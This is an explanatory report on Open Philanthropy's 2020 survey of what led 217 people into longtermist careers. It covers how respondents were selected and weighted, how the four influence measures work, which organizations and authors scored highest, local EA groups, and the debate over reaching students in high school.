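# Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what led people into longtermist careers

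## Who was surveyed, and how their careers were weighted

Open Philanthropy, a funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, surveyed 217 people between September and November 2020 about what had shaped their careers. Most of them worked, or wanted to work, on problems that could affect humanity's long-term future, such as the risks from advanced AI. Eli Rose, then a program associate at Open Philanthropy, ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area. Rose published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in seven posts starting in August 2021.

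Open Philanthropy was paying for efforts to bring capable people into this kind of work, and it wanted to know which efforts had made a difference. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the goal was to make better-informed grants that would support such people and increase their number. A second aim, according to Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, was to evaluate the grants the team had already made. The team ran a similar survey in 2023.

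Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Longtermism, a view common within EA, gives great moral importance to how present actions affect people who may live centuries or millennia from now. Longtermists often work on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines these as risks that could do severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Capacity building, also called field-building or community-building, is work that brings people into a field and supports them there.

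Rose and Zabel coined the term "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" for the questionnaire. It covers EA, longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the parts of rationalist thought that concern how to improve the world. (The rationalists are a loose community, much of it online, devoted to clearer reasoning.) The term includes only ideas that had emerged or grown in the previous 10 to 15 years, so it excludes the work of earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill.

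Several organizations recur in the answers. 80,000 Hours gives advice to people who want to do good through their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and supports local groups. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning skills in workshops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in that field, describes MIRI as historically influential. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. LessWrong is the rationalists' main online forum.

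### Selection

Rose and Zabel recruited respondents through recommendations and did not accept volunteers. They first picked well-connected advisors whose judgment of others they trusted, in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity, research on emerging technologies, and EA and rationalist community-building. They then asked these advisors to recommend people who met four criteria.

1. The person did longtermist priority work or was interested in doing it. This loose term meant whatever Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff saw as high priority, chiefly AI risk, biosecurity and building the communities around these causes.
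2. Open Philanthropy or its advisors expected the person's career to do an unusual amount of good.
3. That expectation had risen substantially since mid-2017. The person might have arrived in the field after that date, come to the advisors' notice after it, or simply impressed them more since.
4. The person knew EA and its neighboring communities well enough, or had a close enough tie to someone who could make the approach, that a long and searching questionnaire would not seem strange.

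The second criterion is vague, and Rose and Zabel gave the advisors two guidelines for applying it. An advisor should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year of their own time to help the person by a substantial but not exceptional amount. The advisor should also be willing to give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization if that were the only way to stop the person from being magically barred from the field forever. Rose expected advisors to interpret these guidelines quite differently from one another, and thought there was a lot of noise in who made the list.

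Zabel then filtered the recommendations, using her own judgment and the opinions of a few other advisors and colleagues. A small number of people were included without meeting all four criteria, some of them by other routes. 80,000 Hours and CFAR also used the questionnaire to evaluate their own work, but Rose did not include the answers they gathered in the results.

Open Philanthropy cared most about what organizations had been doing lately, so it used the mid-2017 rule in the hope that people who had recently become promising had also been influenced recently. This worked only in part. Many respondents had encountered the ideas well before 2017, in 2015 on average, and Rose concluded that two to four years often pass between first hearing of the ideas and becoming involved enough for an advisor to notice. Rose called the resulting group "medium recency".

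Of the 242 people invited, 217 (89.7%) completed the survey. Rose, Zabel or an advisor invited each person, depending on who knew them best, and offered $200, which the respondent could keep or direct to a charity. They told invitees to expect the survey to take two hours. Rose later guessed that it took closer to three, and length was by far the most common complaint. For comparison, the 2020 EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities opened to anyone in the movement, took about 20 minutes and drew 2,166 valid responses.

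Only 25 of the people invited did not respond, so non-response can't have distorted the results much, and the choice of whom to invite matters far more. Rose saw no strong pattern among the 25, though people on the fringes of Open Philanthropy's social network seemed somewhat less likely to respond.

### The respondents

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 39% of respondents held a doctorate or were working toward one, and that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Rose built that list by averaging two international rankings. Adding the University of California, Berkeley, the plausible change with the largest effect, would raise the figure only to 66%. As undergraduates, 44% had attended a university on the list, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to the open EA Survey of 2019.

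About 68% of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, counting biology and computer science but not economics. The open survey's 2019 figure was similar or slightly lower, between 60% and 70%. About 45% of Harvard undergraduates majored in these subjects in 2015.

The selection of respondents may have shaped this profile considerably, as the figures for MIT, Oxford and Cambridge suggest. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT and about 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT had some 4,500 undergraduates in 2019 and the other two about 12,000 each. An MIT undergraduate was therefore roughly twice as likely as one at Oxford or Cambridge to end up in the survey. In the open EA Survey, Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of MIT. Rose supposed that the difference came from Open Philanthropy's selectivity, from whom its staff knew,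 or from the focus on longtermists, but could not say how.

Rose and Zabel also asked respondents how engaged they were with EA, on a five-point scale from having only heard of it to heavy involvement, such as helping to lead a group or working at an EA organization. They copied the wording from the 2020 EA Survey so that the answers would be comparable. Their respondents were much more engaged than the EA Survey's, as one would expect, since the selection criteria screened out people with little connection to EA.

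The respondents were fairly young, and Rose could not tell what kind of longtermist work many of them would take up, or in some cases whether they would take up any. About 15% had clear interest or experience in two or more cause areas.

### Weights

Even within this chosen group, Rose and Zabel thought some careers would do far more good than others. Helping someone with exceptional prospects should therefore count for more than giving the same help to someone with ordinary prospects. A simple headcount might favor a program that did little for the people who mattered most to the funder's aims. So they weighted each respondent by Open Philanthropy's best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career from a longtermist perspective.

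The weights add up. Two respondents with a weight of X together represent as much expected value as one respondent with a weight of 2X. If one program helped two people with weights of 20 each, and another helped a single person with a weight of 40, the two programs would come out level. The weighted share of respondents who gave a certain answer is therefore

sum of the weights of those who gave the answer ÷ sum of all 217 weights,

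where the unweighted share simply counts heads. This asks a lot of the judges. Ranking people would not be enough; they had to estimate how many times more valuable one career would be than another.

Rose and Zabel knew too little about many of the respondents to weight their careers alone, so they asked for help from a few internal advisors and Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and outside advisors who usually voted on the size of grants to the funder's largest EA grantees. Rose and Zabel compiled a short résumé and career plan from each person's survey answers and collected comments from advisors who knew the person. One advisor then proposed weights for all 217 respondents, often with little information. Other advisors entered their own numbers where they disagreed, and anyone could revise a number after discussion. Rose and Zabel then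 put the advisors' numbers on a common scale and averaged them.

Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it all received the same weight, so the judges did not have to rank their colleagues.

Only the survey's staff and the advisors who had helped set the weights could see them, because ranking people's careers felt "weird and risky" to Rose and could embarrass those ranked. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute the weighted results or try different weights. Rose also withheld some of the other data to protect respondents' privacy and to avoid a full public ranking of organizations, but invited people who needed more for their work to ask for it.

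Rose called the weights guesses and said that some individuals would get meaningfully different ones if the exercise were repeated. People with longer records also tended to get higher weights. Those who had worked in the field for years had had time to do something impressive, while the judges knew little about newcomers and tended to place them near the average. The third selection criterion widened this gap, since it mostly kept out people who had been in the field for years without achieving much.

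As a check, Rose reran the analysis without anyone whose weight was 25 or less. This removed about the lowest 30% of respondents, generally those the judges knew least. The main results changed little, which is reassuring for the unweighted figures. It is a weak test of the weighted figures, because people with low weights contributed little to those totals. Errors about the few people with very large weights would affect the weighted results most, and this check does not test for them. Even with weighting, the standing of some organizations depended on which version of a score Rose used.

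A more basic problem, which better guesses would not fix, is that the weights express the views of the funder and people close to it. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* lists the committee that helped set the weights as the investigator for $7.5 million in grants to CEA in February 2021, and CEA was among the organizations that respondents rated. A high weighted score means that something helped the people this group already thought most promising. The survey cannot show whether the group was right about them.

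### Biases in the sample

The survey mainly recorded successes, because it reached people who had entered longtermist work or were on their way into it. Rose acknowledged that it captured very little about people who had started down that path and left, or who might have taken it under other conditions. It would have missed anyone the movement had driven away entirely, though it might have included some people who were partly put off. If a workshop set ten people on a promising career and permanently repelled thirty others, only the ten could appear in the results. The answers are therefore much better evidence about what helped than about what did harm, and they cannot show what proportion of the people who encountered a program benefited from it.

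Some of the advisors who recommended respondents worked at organizations that respondents later rated. Rose flagged this as a possible source of bias. It could arise without favoritism, because staff tend to know the people who have passed through their organization's programs, and those people are the most likely to credit it. Leaders at 80,000 Hours, CEA, MIRI, CFAR and FHI also commented on the questionnaire before it went out.

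The results are also skewed toward certain years, because the mid-2017 rule removed many people who had become prominent earlier, and the newest arrivals had not yet had time to become known to the advisors. Rose thought, without clean data, that most of the recorded impacts happened between 2015 and 2018. An organization that did its best work before or after those years will look weaker than it was.

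The open EA Survey provides a partial check on these concerns. Among its highly engaged longtermists, the results are very similar to Open Philanthropy's wherever the two surveys can be compared directly. This makes it less likely that the advisors' personal networks produced the main findings. The comparison does little to address the absence of people who left the movement, since they are unlikely to fill in the EA Survey either.

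No question had more than 217 answers, and many had fewer. Rose ran no significance tests and relied mostly on averages, graphs and the respondents' own words. Rose defended the small sample by arguing that people like the respondents are rare, so 217 of them make up a substantial fraction of the total. Rose added that each seemed to represent so much expected value that it was worth knowing what even five of them found important.

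The first argument has a sound statistical basis. For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 217 people from a very large population has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points. If the population were, for illustration, only 400, the margin would shrink to about 4.5 points. But Open Philanthropy did not sample at random, and it invited a large fraction only of the people it and its advisors already knew. Rose expected to have missed many others.

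A commenter on Rose's post thought that Rose had been too modest about what the data could support. The commenter argued that because each respondent had rated many things, the survey had more statistical power than the number of respondents suggested, and analysts could better account for differences between individuals. For example, 200 people rating ten items each would supply 2,000 data points. This argument is strongest for comparisons between items. If the same people rate both 80,000 Hours and CFAR, a generous rater raises both scores, leaving the difference between them about the same. Ten answers from one person still provide less information than ten answers from different people, though, and more ratings per respondent would not add anyone the advisors had overlooked.

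## How influence was scored, and which organizations, writings and people came out highest

Seven influences scored well on most of Rose's measures: 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote many of the essays that LessWrong grew around. Singer is a moral philosopher whose arguments for helping distant strangers inspired much of EA. Below these seven, an organization's rank could depend heavily on how Rose and Zabel asked the question and whose answers received more weight.

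### Four measures

Rose and Zabel first asked about respondents' lives without naming any organization. Respondents had to think of anything since age 11 that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Going to university did not count if most of those peers had gone too. Respondents wrote about their teenage years, then their adult lives, then the people who had affected them directly. Finally, they picked the four factors that had mattered most.

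These picks produced 867 listings, and the first measure is an influence's share of them. Open Philanthropy's *What Helped and Hindered Our Respondents* explains that Rose sorted the listings by hand and sometimes split one between two recipients. If someone credited career coaching from 80,000 Hours, for instance, the organization and the coach each got half a listing. The answers varied so much that even the leaders had few listings. CEA, CFAR and FHI came third, fourth and fifth before weighting, but each was listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so a handful of different answers could have reordered them.

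For the second measure, Rose read the same open answers, tagged every organization, work or person mentioned, and calculated the share of respondents who mentioned each one. This provides more data and picks up things that helped many people moderately, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a life-changing event.

Respondents then saw a list of 34 influences. These were organizations, works such as books and blogs, and discussion platforms, a category that included online forums and local groups. Respondents rated how each had affected their positive impact, and Rose turned the ratings into impact points, the third measure:

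| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot | 10 |
| Helped | 3 |
| Slightly helped | 1 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

Rose and Zabel told respondents to use each of the two extreme ratings no more than three times. Respondents could give one influence several ratings, which Rose averaged. Someone who chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped" therefore contributed (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. An influence's weighted share is

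sum of (respondent's weight × points given to this influence) ÷ the same sum for all influences,

and the unweighted share sets every weight to 1. The total at the bottom includes influences that respondents wrote in themselves.

For the fourth measure, respondents named the three influences on the list that had helped them most, and Rose calculated the share of answers that named each one. Respondents could again write in influences that weren't on it, but write-ins made up only 6% of the answers.

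The four measures differ in whether respondents had the list in view and in whether smaller effects count:

| | Largest effects only | Effects of all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list (unprompted) | Top factor listings | Free-text mentions |
| With the list (prompted) | Top influence listings | Impact points |

### What weighting does to a score

Weighting the responses can change which program ranks higher. Suppose one person with a weight of 200 says that program A helped a lot, worth 10 points, and five people with weights of 20 each say that program B helped, worth 3 points each. Without weights, B leads by 15 points (5 × 3) to 10. With weights, A leads by 2,000 points (200 × 10) to 300 (5 × 20 × 3). If these were the only two programs, weighting would raise A's share of the points from 40% to 87%.

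OpenAI did very well on the weighted versions of impact points and top influence listings, but substantially worse on the unweighted versions. Rose attributed the gap to OpenAI's own employees, who tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their expected impact. Rose added that the credit might in some cases belong to individuals or small teams within the company.

A job at OpenAI could have raised both an employee's weight and OpenAI's rating. If the judges overestimated the value of such jobs, the weighted score would magnify the mistake. The judgment was also soon out of date, because a group of employees left OpenAI after the survey and formed Anthropic.

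Influences that helped many respondents generally also helped a large share of those with high weights. OpenAI was one of the few exceptions. Overall, the weighted and unweighted results differed only moderately. Rose preferred the weighted results for readers who care about effects on the world and trust Open Philanthropy's judgment of careers.

### Answers with and without the list

Respondents answered quite differently when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the two prompted measures but 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its prompted rank. Some respondents may have been crediting Open Philanthropy for organizations it funded, and all of them knew that Open Philanthropy would read their answers with their names attached.

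That explanation does not cover local EA groups, which moved in the opposite direction. They came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted unprompted measures, but fourth or seventh on the prompted ones.

Some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone might name a CFAR workshop but not FHI among the four most important factors in their life, then pick FHI but not CFAR when choosing three items from the list. Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about ten (20%) had made this kind of switch. That is a small number of people, but it suggests that many respondents had no settled ranking.

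Rose was inclined to distrust the prompted answers more, because prompts can act as leading questions. Asked whether an organization had helped them, people might unconsciously answer whether they liked it. But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten, and some kinds of help are easier to forget than others. The open questions involved some prompting too, since respondents knew that the survey was about EA. Rose could not say which kind of question gave more accurate answers.

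Rose was also unsure whether people overestimate minor influences when they tell the story of their lives, perhaps by crediting a literature class with making them more empathetic, but found the idea plausible. If they do, the measures that count only the largest effects are preferable. Those measures also favor an influence that transforms a few people over one that moderately helps many, even if the total benefit is the same.

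Every measure had flaws and Rose saw no clear way to weigh them against one another, so Open Philanthropy recommended giving all four about equal weight. This is a sensible default that balances prompted answers with unprompted ones, and measures of large effects with measures of effects of all sizes. It does not remove errors that all four measures share, such as those from faulty memories or the choice of respondents. Rose also thought the disagreement among the measures was a reason to treat the results in general with some suspicion.

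### The highest scorers

Rose sorted the best performers into two tiers and did not rank them within each tier. The first tier holds the seven influences named at the start of this section, which reached at least the top ten on many of the measures. The second tier holds OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong, which matched or beat the first tier on some measures or versions of a measure but did much worse on others. Rose did not adjust the tiers for an influence's size or cost, so a large organization could enter the first tier just by reaching more people.

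The published results include only the top ten scores for each measure, because Rose feared that a full list would make readers think worse of the low scorers than the evidence justified.

Most of CEA's impact points came from its EA Global conferences and the related EAGx conferences. The list had a separate entry for local groups, which CEA also supports. Respondents named these groups as a top factor far more often than any of the other 33 influences, according to Open Philanthropy's post on EA groups.

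Second-tier positions could be unstable. CFAR, for example, came fourth on unweighted top factor listings, one place above FHI, a first-tier organization. Its credit came from its main workshops and two programs it ran with MIRI: the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and a summer fellowship on AI safety. Rose split credit for the joint programs equally between CFAR and MIRI, as CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon recommended. Each rank was based on so few listings that a different split might have moved CFAR up or down.

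LessWrong had two entries on the list because a new team took over the site in about 2017. Rose combined the entries when placing LessWrong in the second tier. Respondents rated Yudkowsky's writings separately, although many of these writings first appeared on LessWrong or are closely associated with it. A combined entry for the site and Yudkowsky, its most prominent author, would have scored higher than either did alone.

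Rose and Zabel also asked how respondents felt about each influence, on a scale from very negative to very positive, and encouraged them to voice even criticisms based only on gut feeling. Rose then calculated what share of the non-neutral answers were positive. If 18 people liked an organization, 2 disliked it and 30 were neutral, it would score 90%. Rose left out the neutral answers because some people probably chose "neutral" when they had no opinion. A second calculation did the same for reports of having been helped or hindered.

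Many influences scored 100% on feelings. The ten that Rose classed as rationalist or close to it tended to score lower, and respondents more often said that these had hindered them. Some rationalist organizations and writings still scored highly, and the lowest score, 17%, went to an influence outside the rationalist group. CFAR and LessWrong are both part of the rationalist community, but Rose did not publish scores for individual items, so the pattern may not apply to either.

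These reactions had little effect on the overall ranking. Ratings of hindrance accounted for less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, and every influence ended with a positive total. This is weak evidence that the influences did little harm, because the survey was biased toward success stories.

### Organizations, writings and people

Depending on the measure, organizations received 60–70% of the credit that went to the 34 influences, works received 20–30%, and groups and other discussion platforms received 10–20%. Organizations' share was about 10 percentage points higher on top influence listings than on impact points or top factor listings, and Rose did not know why.

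The split depends partly on how Rose and Zabel defined the categories. For example, they counted Bostrom's books as works but FHI, which he directed, as an organization. On the prompted measures, the split also depends on how many items of each type the list included.

In the top factor listings, where respondents could name anyone, about 40% of the credit went to organizations, 30% to specific people, 15% to works and 10% to groups and platforms. "Specific people" means those who had affected a respondent directly, for instance through conversation or advice. Some of them had scores comparable to those of whole organizations, though they were not known mainly for their writing. Rose considered this result less robust than the one for authors, because the list of 34 had no entries for personal contact and the prompted measures could not confirm it.

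Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey of the wider movement, gives this some support. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, respondents most often named personal contact with others in EA, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local EA groups. GiveWell appears in neither of Rose's tiers, probably because it mainly recommends charities in global health and Rose's respondents were mostly longtermists.

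These percentages cover only part of what respondents credited. About 62% of the 867 top factor listings named neither a specific person nor anything on the list of 34, so organizations' 40% share of the rest is about 15% of all listings. Some of the 62% concerned EA in general, such as "EA community", but about half of all listings had no clear connection with the movement, such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind.

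### Whether a few efforts did most of the good

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done more than a hundred times as much good as the others. The results moved them toward thinking that impact was spread more evenly. The best influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total.

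The 10% ceiling is more informative than the ratio, because the ratio depends on whichever items came last. If three of the 34 influences had each earned a hundred times as many points as each of the other 31, those three would have held 300 of every 331 points, or 91%. No three influences can actually have held more than 30%.

The scoring could have understated differences in influence, because "helped a lot" earns only ten times as many points as "slightly helped", however large the real gap was. If a conference set 20 people on new careers and a blog post gave another 20 a little encouragement, the conference would get 200 points and the post 20, even if the conference had done a thousand times as much good. The other measures count each listing or mention once, regardless of how much the influence mattered.

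The limit on extreme ratings stops a generous respondent from giving everything 10 points, which would hide differences between influences. It also forces someone with five decisive influences to give two of them a lower rating.

If the same three influences had mattered far more than the rest to everyone, the scale would probably still have shown it. If every respondent had given those three 10 points each and the other 31 one point each, the three would have received 30 of every 61 points, or 49%. The actual scores are too evenly spread for that, so different people must have owed their progress to different things. The scores don't show whether, for any one person, a single influence mattered a hundred times more than the rest.

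The choice of the 34 influences probably narrowed the range as well. Rose and Zabel listed things they already expected to matter, which left out most small or failed efforts. They don't seem to have missed anything major, since the open answers revealed no unlisted influence that had been important to many respondents. The nearest thing to a surprise, the blog *Wait But Why*, mattered to only a few. The missing influences were therefore mostly weak, and the gap between the best efforts and a typical attempt at community-building could be much larger than the gap between the strongest and weakest influences on the list.

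## Local groups, first contact and the best age to hear of the ideas

Local EA groups were a single entry on the list of 34, but respondents who had dealt with one named 66 different groups. Most, such as Yale EA and EA London, were based at a university or in a city. A few, such as an AI safety reading group, focused on a particular topic. Open Philanthropy's post on EA groups leaves out the meetups for readers of LessWrong and related blogs, which had their own entry.

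Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group. They rated local groups only as a single category, so Rose used their written answers to work out which group each person meant, and could not tell in 10 cases. Rose then gave each group impact points on the usual scale. In 8 of the 155 cases, Rose changed the rating, for example from "helped" to "slightly helped" because the respondent hardly mentioned the group when describing what had mattered.

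| Groups | Share of unweighted points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Credit was much more concentrated among groups than on the full list of influences, where none received more than 10% of the points. Four universities received about half of the points that went to groups. The other 11 universities in the top 15 together got 12% of the unweighted points and 8% of the weighted ones. The University of California, Berkeley, which is not on Rose's list, would have added 4 percentage points to the top universities' weighted share. Harvard's figure combines four groups.

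Rose thought the uneven spread suggested that there might be, or might once have been, room for much more impact at universities like Princeton and MIT. That is a reasonable guess, but the figures don't show that a new group there would do as well as Oxford's.

One reason is that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had existed for much longer than some of the others, which started in 2016 or later. Since most of the impacts in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, a group founded in 2016 had little time to earn points.

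A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said this role drew them further into EA. A new group could do the same for its organizers, but it can have only a few of them. The survey also leaves out the many group members who were not invited to take part. If ten of one group's 1,000 members became respondents, and five of another group's 50 did, the first group would probably score higher even though the second had the better success rate.

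MIT is a puzzling case because it supplied many respondents for its size without a group that scored as highly as Oxford's. A stronger group might have brought many more MIT students into longtermist work, or it might mostly have attracted people who would have gotten involved anyway.

### How respondents first heard of the ideas

Rose and Zabel asked respondents for a short "origin story" and then asked how they had first learned about EA or EA-adjacent ideas. Rose read the answers and gave each person up to three tags for the source of first contact. About 15% got more than one tag, because they did not make clear which source came first or because they had found several independently at around the same time. For instance, someone might have read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and separately come across the 80,000 Hours website.

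Personal contact was the most common tag. Rose used it only if a friend, partner or relative had been central to the experience. If a friend merely recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online, and the respondent loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Rose admitted that this distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent". Rose also counted every first contact that had involved someone the respondent knew, even slightly, and found 79 among the 217 respondents (36%), about 10 percentage points more than under the narrower tag.

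As far as respondents' answers show, no individual introduced more than two of them to EA, so the survey shows no sign of a few exceptional recruiters whom a funder could support. The survey also found that some people had as much impact as whole organizations, but that finding counted help of any kind, including advice given years after a respondent first heard of EA.

Open Philanthropy's post on first contact gives some detail about the other routes:

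- The tag for 80,000 Hours covered only its website. Many respondents did not say how they had found it, but four had been searching online for something about careers that do good, and two had a friend who recommended it.
- Rose counted Peter Singer's work only where it mentioned EA, as his TED talk does. Several respondents had read older works such as *Animal Liberation* and discovered EA later by another route, so the tag understates how many people Singer reached first.
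- The blog *Wait But Why* introduced half as many people as Giving What We Can, an organization that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Some had read its post on superintelligent AI and others its post on careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. Rose thought this surprisingly effective for a blog.
- School classes accounted for about 4% of respondents. All but one of these classes were at university, and all but one were in philosophy. Singer's own course at Princeton introduced two people.
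- Those who first met the ideas through a local group had most often attended one of its events. Others had seen a university mailing list, a stall at an activities fair or a list of student societies.

Thirteen respondents (6%) said they discovered two parts of this world, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, separately and only later learned that the two were connected. Rose had not asked about this and suspected the true figure was much higher.

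The open EA Survey of 2020 asked a similar question, but respondents had to choose a single answer from a list. Rethink Priorities reports that personal contact also came first in that survey, with 16.3%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 12.8%. The 80,000 Hours figure may be somewhat high, because a quarter of respondents had reached the survey through a link from 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 8%, but that overcorrects, since people who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are more likely to hear about the survey from it.

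Rose thought the two sets of results were similar wherever they could be compared. Personal contact, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's novel were somewhat more common among Open Philanthropy's respondents. Podcasts were less common, at about 2% against 7%, probably because Open Philanthropy's survey reached few people who had become involved as recently as 2020. In the EA Survey, 3% of people who became involved before 2017 had first heard of EA on a podcast, compared with 15.2% of those who joined in 2020. About 59% of those podcast introductions came from Sam Harris, who interviewed the EA philosopher William MacAskill that year.

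School classes were twice as common in Open Philanthropy's survey, at 4% against 2%, but 4% of 217 is only about nine people. A commenter on Rose's post put the 95% confidence intervals at roughly 2.1–7.7% and 1.3–2.5%, which overlap, so the difference could be chance. A later Rethink Priorities analysis of the EA Survey gives a small reason to think the difference is real. It found that people who had first heard of EA through a course or a personal contact tended to be more engaged than average, even after allowing for age and time in the movement. Open Philanthropy's respondents were highly engaged, so one would expect both routes to be more common among them.

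### The age they heard, and the age they would have chosen

The median respondent first heard of the ideas at 20, and the mean age was about 21. Weighting the answers made little difference. About 27% had heard of them by 18, and 9% by 16. Rethink Priorities reports a median age of 24 in the EA Survey, but that is the age at which people got involved, which is usually later than when they first heard of the ideas.

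Rose and Zabel also asked respondents what the best age to hear of the ideas would have been, and 82% answered. The mean and median were both about 16. The answers were free text, so Rose converted them to numbers, using the middle of any range and counting "in high school" as 16. Three people said age 0, and a handful of others named ages under 10. Six more said something like "the earlier the better", which Rose arbitrarily coded as 12. Leaving those six out would raise the mean to 16.3 and the median to 16.5.

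The vaguest answers therefore have little effect on the average. But it is less precise than it looks, because anyone who wrote "in high school" counted as exactly 16. A safer reading is "during high school, before choosing what to study".

The reasons respondents gave also fit that reading. Many wished they had known about EA before university because it would have changed their choice of subject. Some would have liked to do their soul-searching before university so they could make better use of their time there. Some of those who named an age below 16 said they had already been interested in ethics by then, and a few had been unhappy with how little their conventional volunteering seemed to achieve.

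Only five people, about 3% of those who answered, wished they had heard of the ideas two to four years later than they did. Three of the five had heard of them at 18 or younger, and those three make up about 6% of everyone who heard that early.

### The case for high-school outreach

Rose considered these answers a meaningful reason to view high school outreach more favorably, but acknowledged two possible biases. Respondents might want, perhaps unconsciously, to present themselves as having always been sympathetic to EA. They might also misremember their younger selves as thinking more like they do now. Rose tried to allow for both biases and still found the answers persuasive.

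The survey's bias toward success stories seems at least as serious here, since the respondents would not include anyone whom EA had put off for good at 15. The low share who wished they had heard of the ideas later is therefore weak evidence that early contact is safe. The practical point about choosing a degree is a stronger argument for early contact, because it doesn't depend on how receptive respondents really were as teenagers.

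Outreach to high schoolers was already under discussion when the survey began. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck (2020) drew several points from Zabel and argued that people in EA had become too pessimistic about it. Buck argued that earlier attempts had failed because they were brief and barely selective, and that similar efforts with university students would have failed too. Buck saw a better model in SPARC, a summer program for teenagers with proven talent in science and mathematics, and noted that some of its alumni had gone on to promising work.

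Buck accepted that younger recruits take longer to become useful and calculated how much the delay would reduce their value. If work loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, reaching someone four years earlier is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). High-school outreach would then have to cost about a third less per recruit to break even, which Buck thought plausible. The calculation assumes the two recruits are otherwise alike, so it leaves out any benefit from a better choice of degree and the chance that a teenager loses interest before starting a career.

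Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities replied that a student recruited in high school has four years of university in which to drift away. He added that good students at that age often try hard to please authority figures, so their enthusiasm may not last. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted that EA had much distinctive advice for teenagers, since most can already find out that quantitative subjects keep options open. He still preferred outreach at top universities, where groups had a record of success.

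Other replies concerned the risk to students. Matthew van der Merwe pointed out that ESPR, a similar program in Europe, had taken on a helper who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse. The helper had invited a minor to leave the camp early and come along to a festival. Staff stepped in, and CFAR, which helped run the program, did not believe that any student had been harmed. Van der Merwe still thought the episode was a strong reason not to expand such programs without good evidence that the organizers had learned from it. Open Philanthropy's survey asked adults what would have helped their careers, so it provides almost no evidence about this risk.

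The survey helps settle a dispute about how young people are when they first hear of EA. Buck recalled that about two thirds of those at a workshop for newer longtermists raised their hands when asked whether they had heard of it before 18. Todd thought the group was unrepresentative, because the most engaged people in the EA Survey had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. Rose's figure of 27% by the age of 18 is much closer to Todd's view.

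The EA Survey also provides a check that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own past. Rethink Priorities found that engagement was highest among people who got involved at about 20, and lower among those who joined younger or older. Todd first said that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than those who joined at 40, but withdrew this in June 2021 after Rose looked at the data and found a mistake. According to David Moss of Rethink Priorities, people in the 2019 data who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, and those who joined at 17 matched those who joined at 22 or 23. Those who joined at 15 or 16 seemed somewhat less engaged, but there were too few of them to be sure.

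Reaching people in their last year or two of high school seems to work about as well as reaching them at university, at least among those who stay involved. The data don't show the advantage for reaching people earlier that respondents' own answers suggest. But engagement is only a rough proxy for impact, and someone who chose a more useful degree at 17 might do more good without being more involved in EA.

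### Programs that might have helped

In an optional part of the survey, Rose and Zabel asked how to attract people "very, very similar" to the respondent. They hoped this wording would keep the advice close to the respondents' direct experience. The 126 people who answered (58%) gave widely varied advice, and Rose saw no single program that everybody wanted.

A later question, also optional, described nine kinds of support. Respondents picked any that they thought would have been very useful to them personally, supposing that someone ran them reasonably well:

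- courses on EA and longtermism, from a four-day workshop to a full semester
- a summer program for high-school students
- a summer program for university students
- more online content for people in their teens and early twenties
- more social events with others doing longtermist work
- regular meetings with a mentor
- scholarships and other early funding
- help with starting projects, such as legal advice, lists of possible co-founders and someone to consult about ways a project could do harm
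- intensive coaching in reasoning, motivation and productivity, as in CFAR's workshops

Respondents could also write in their own idea or choose "none of the above", and 64% selected at least one option. They did not have to choose between, say, a mentor and a scholarship that cost ten times as much, so their answers can show which kinds of help appealed to them, but not which ones a funder should pay for first.

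The high-school option is also an imperfect test of the case for early outreach, because Rose and Zabel described a summer program for students who were already somewhat engaged with the ideas, and nearly three quarters of respondents had not heard of them by age 18. The option for online content was a better test, since its stated purpose was to get people engaged earlier and to increase the total number who became engaged.

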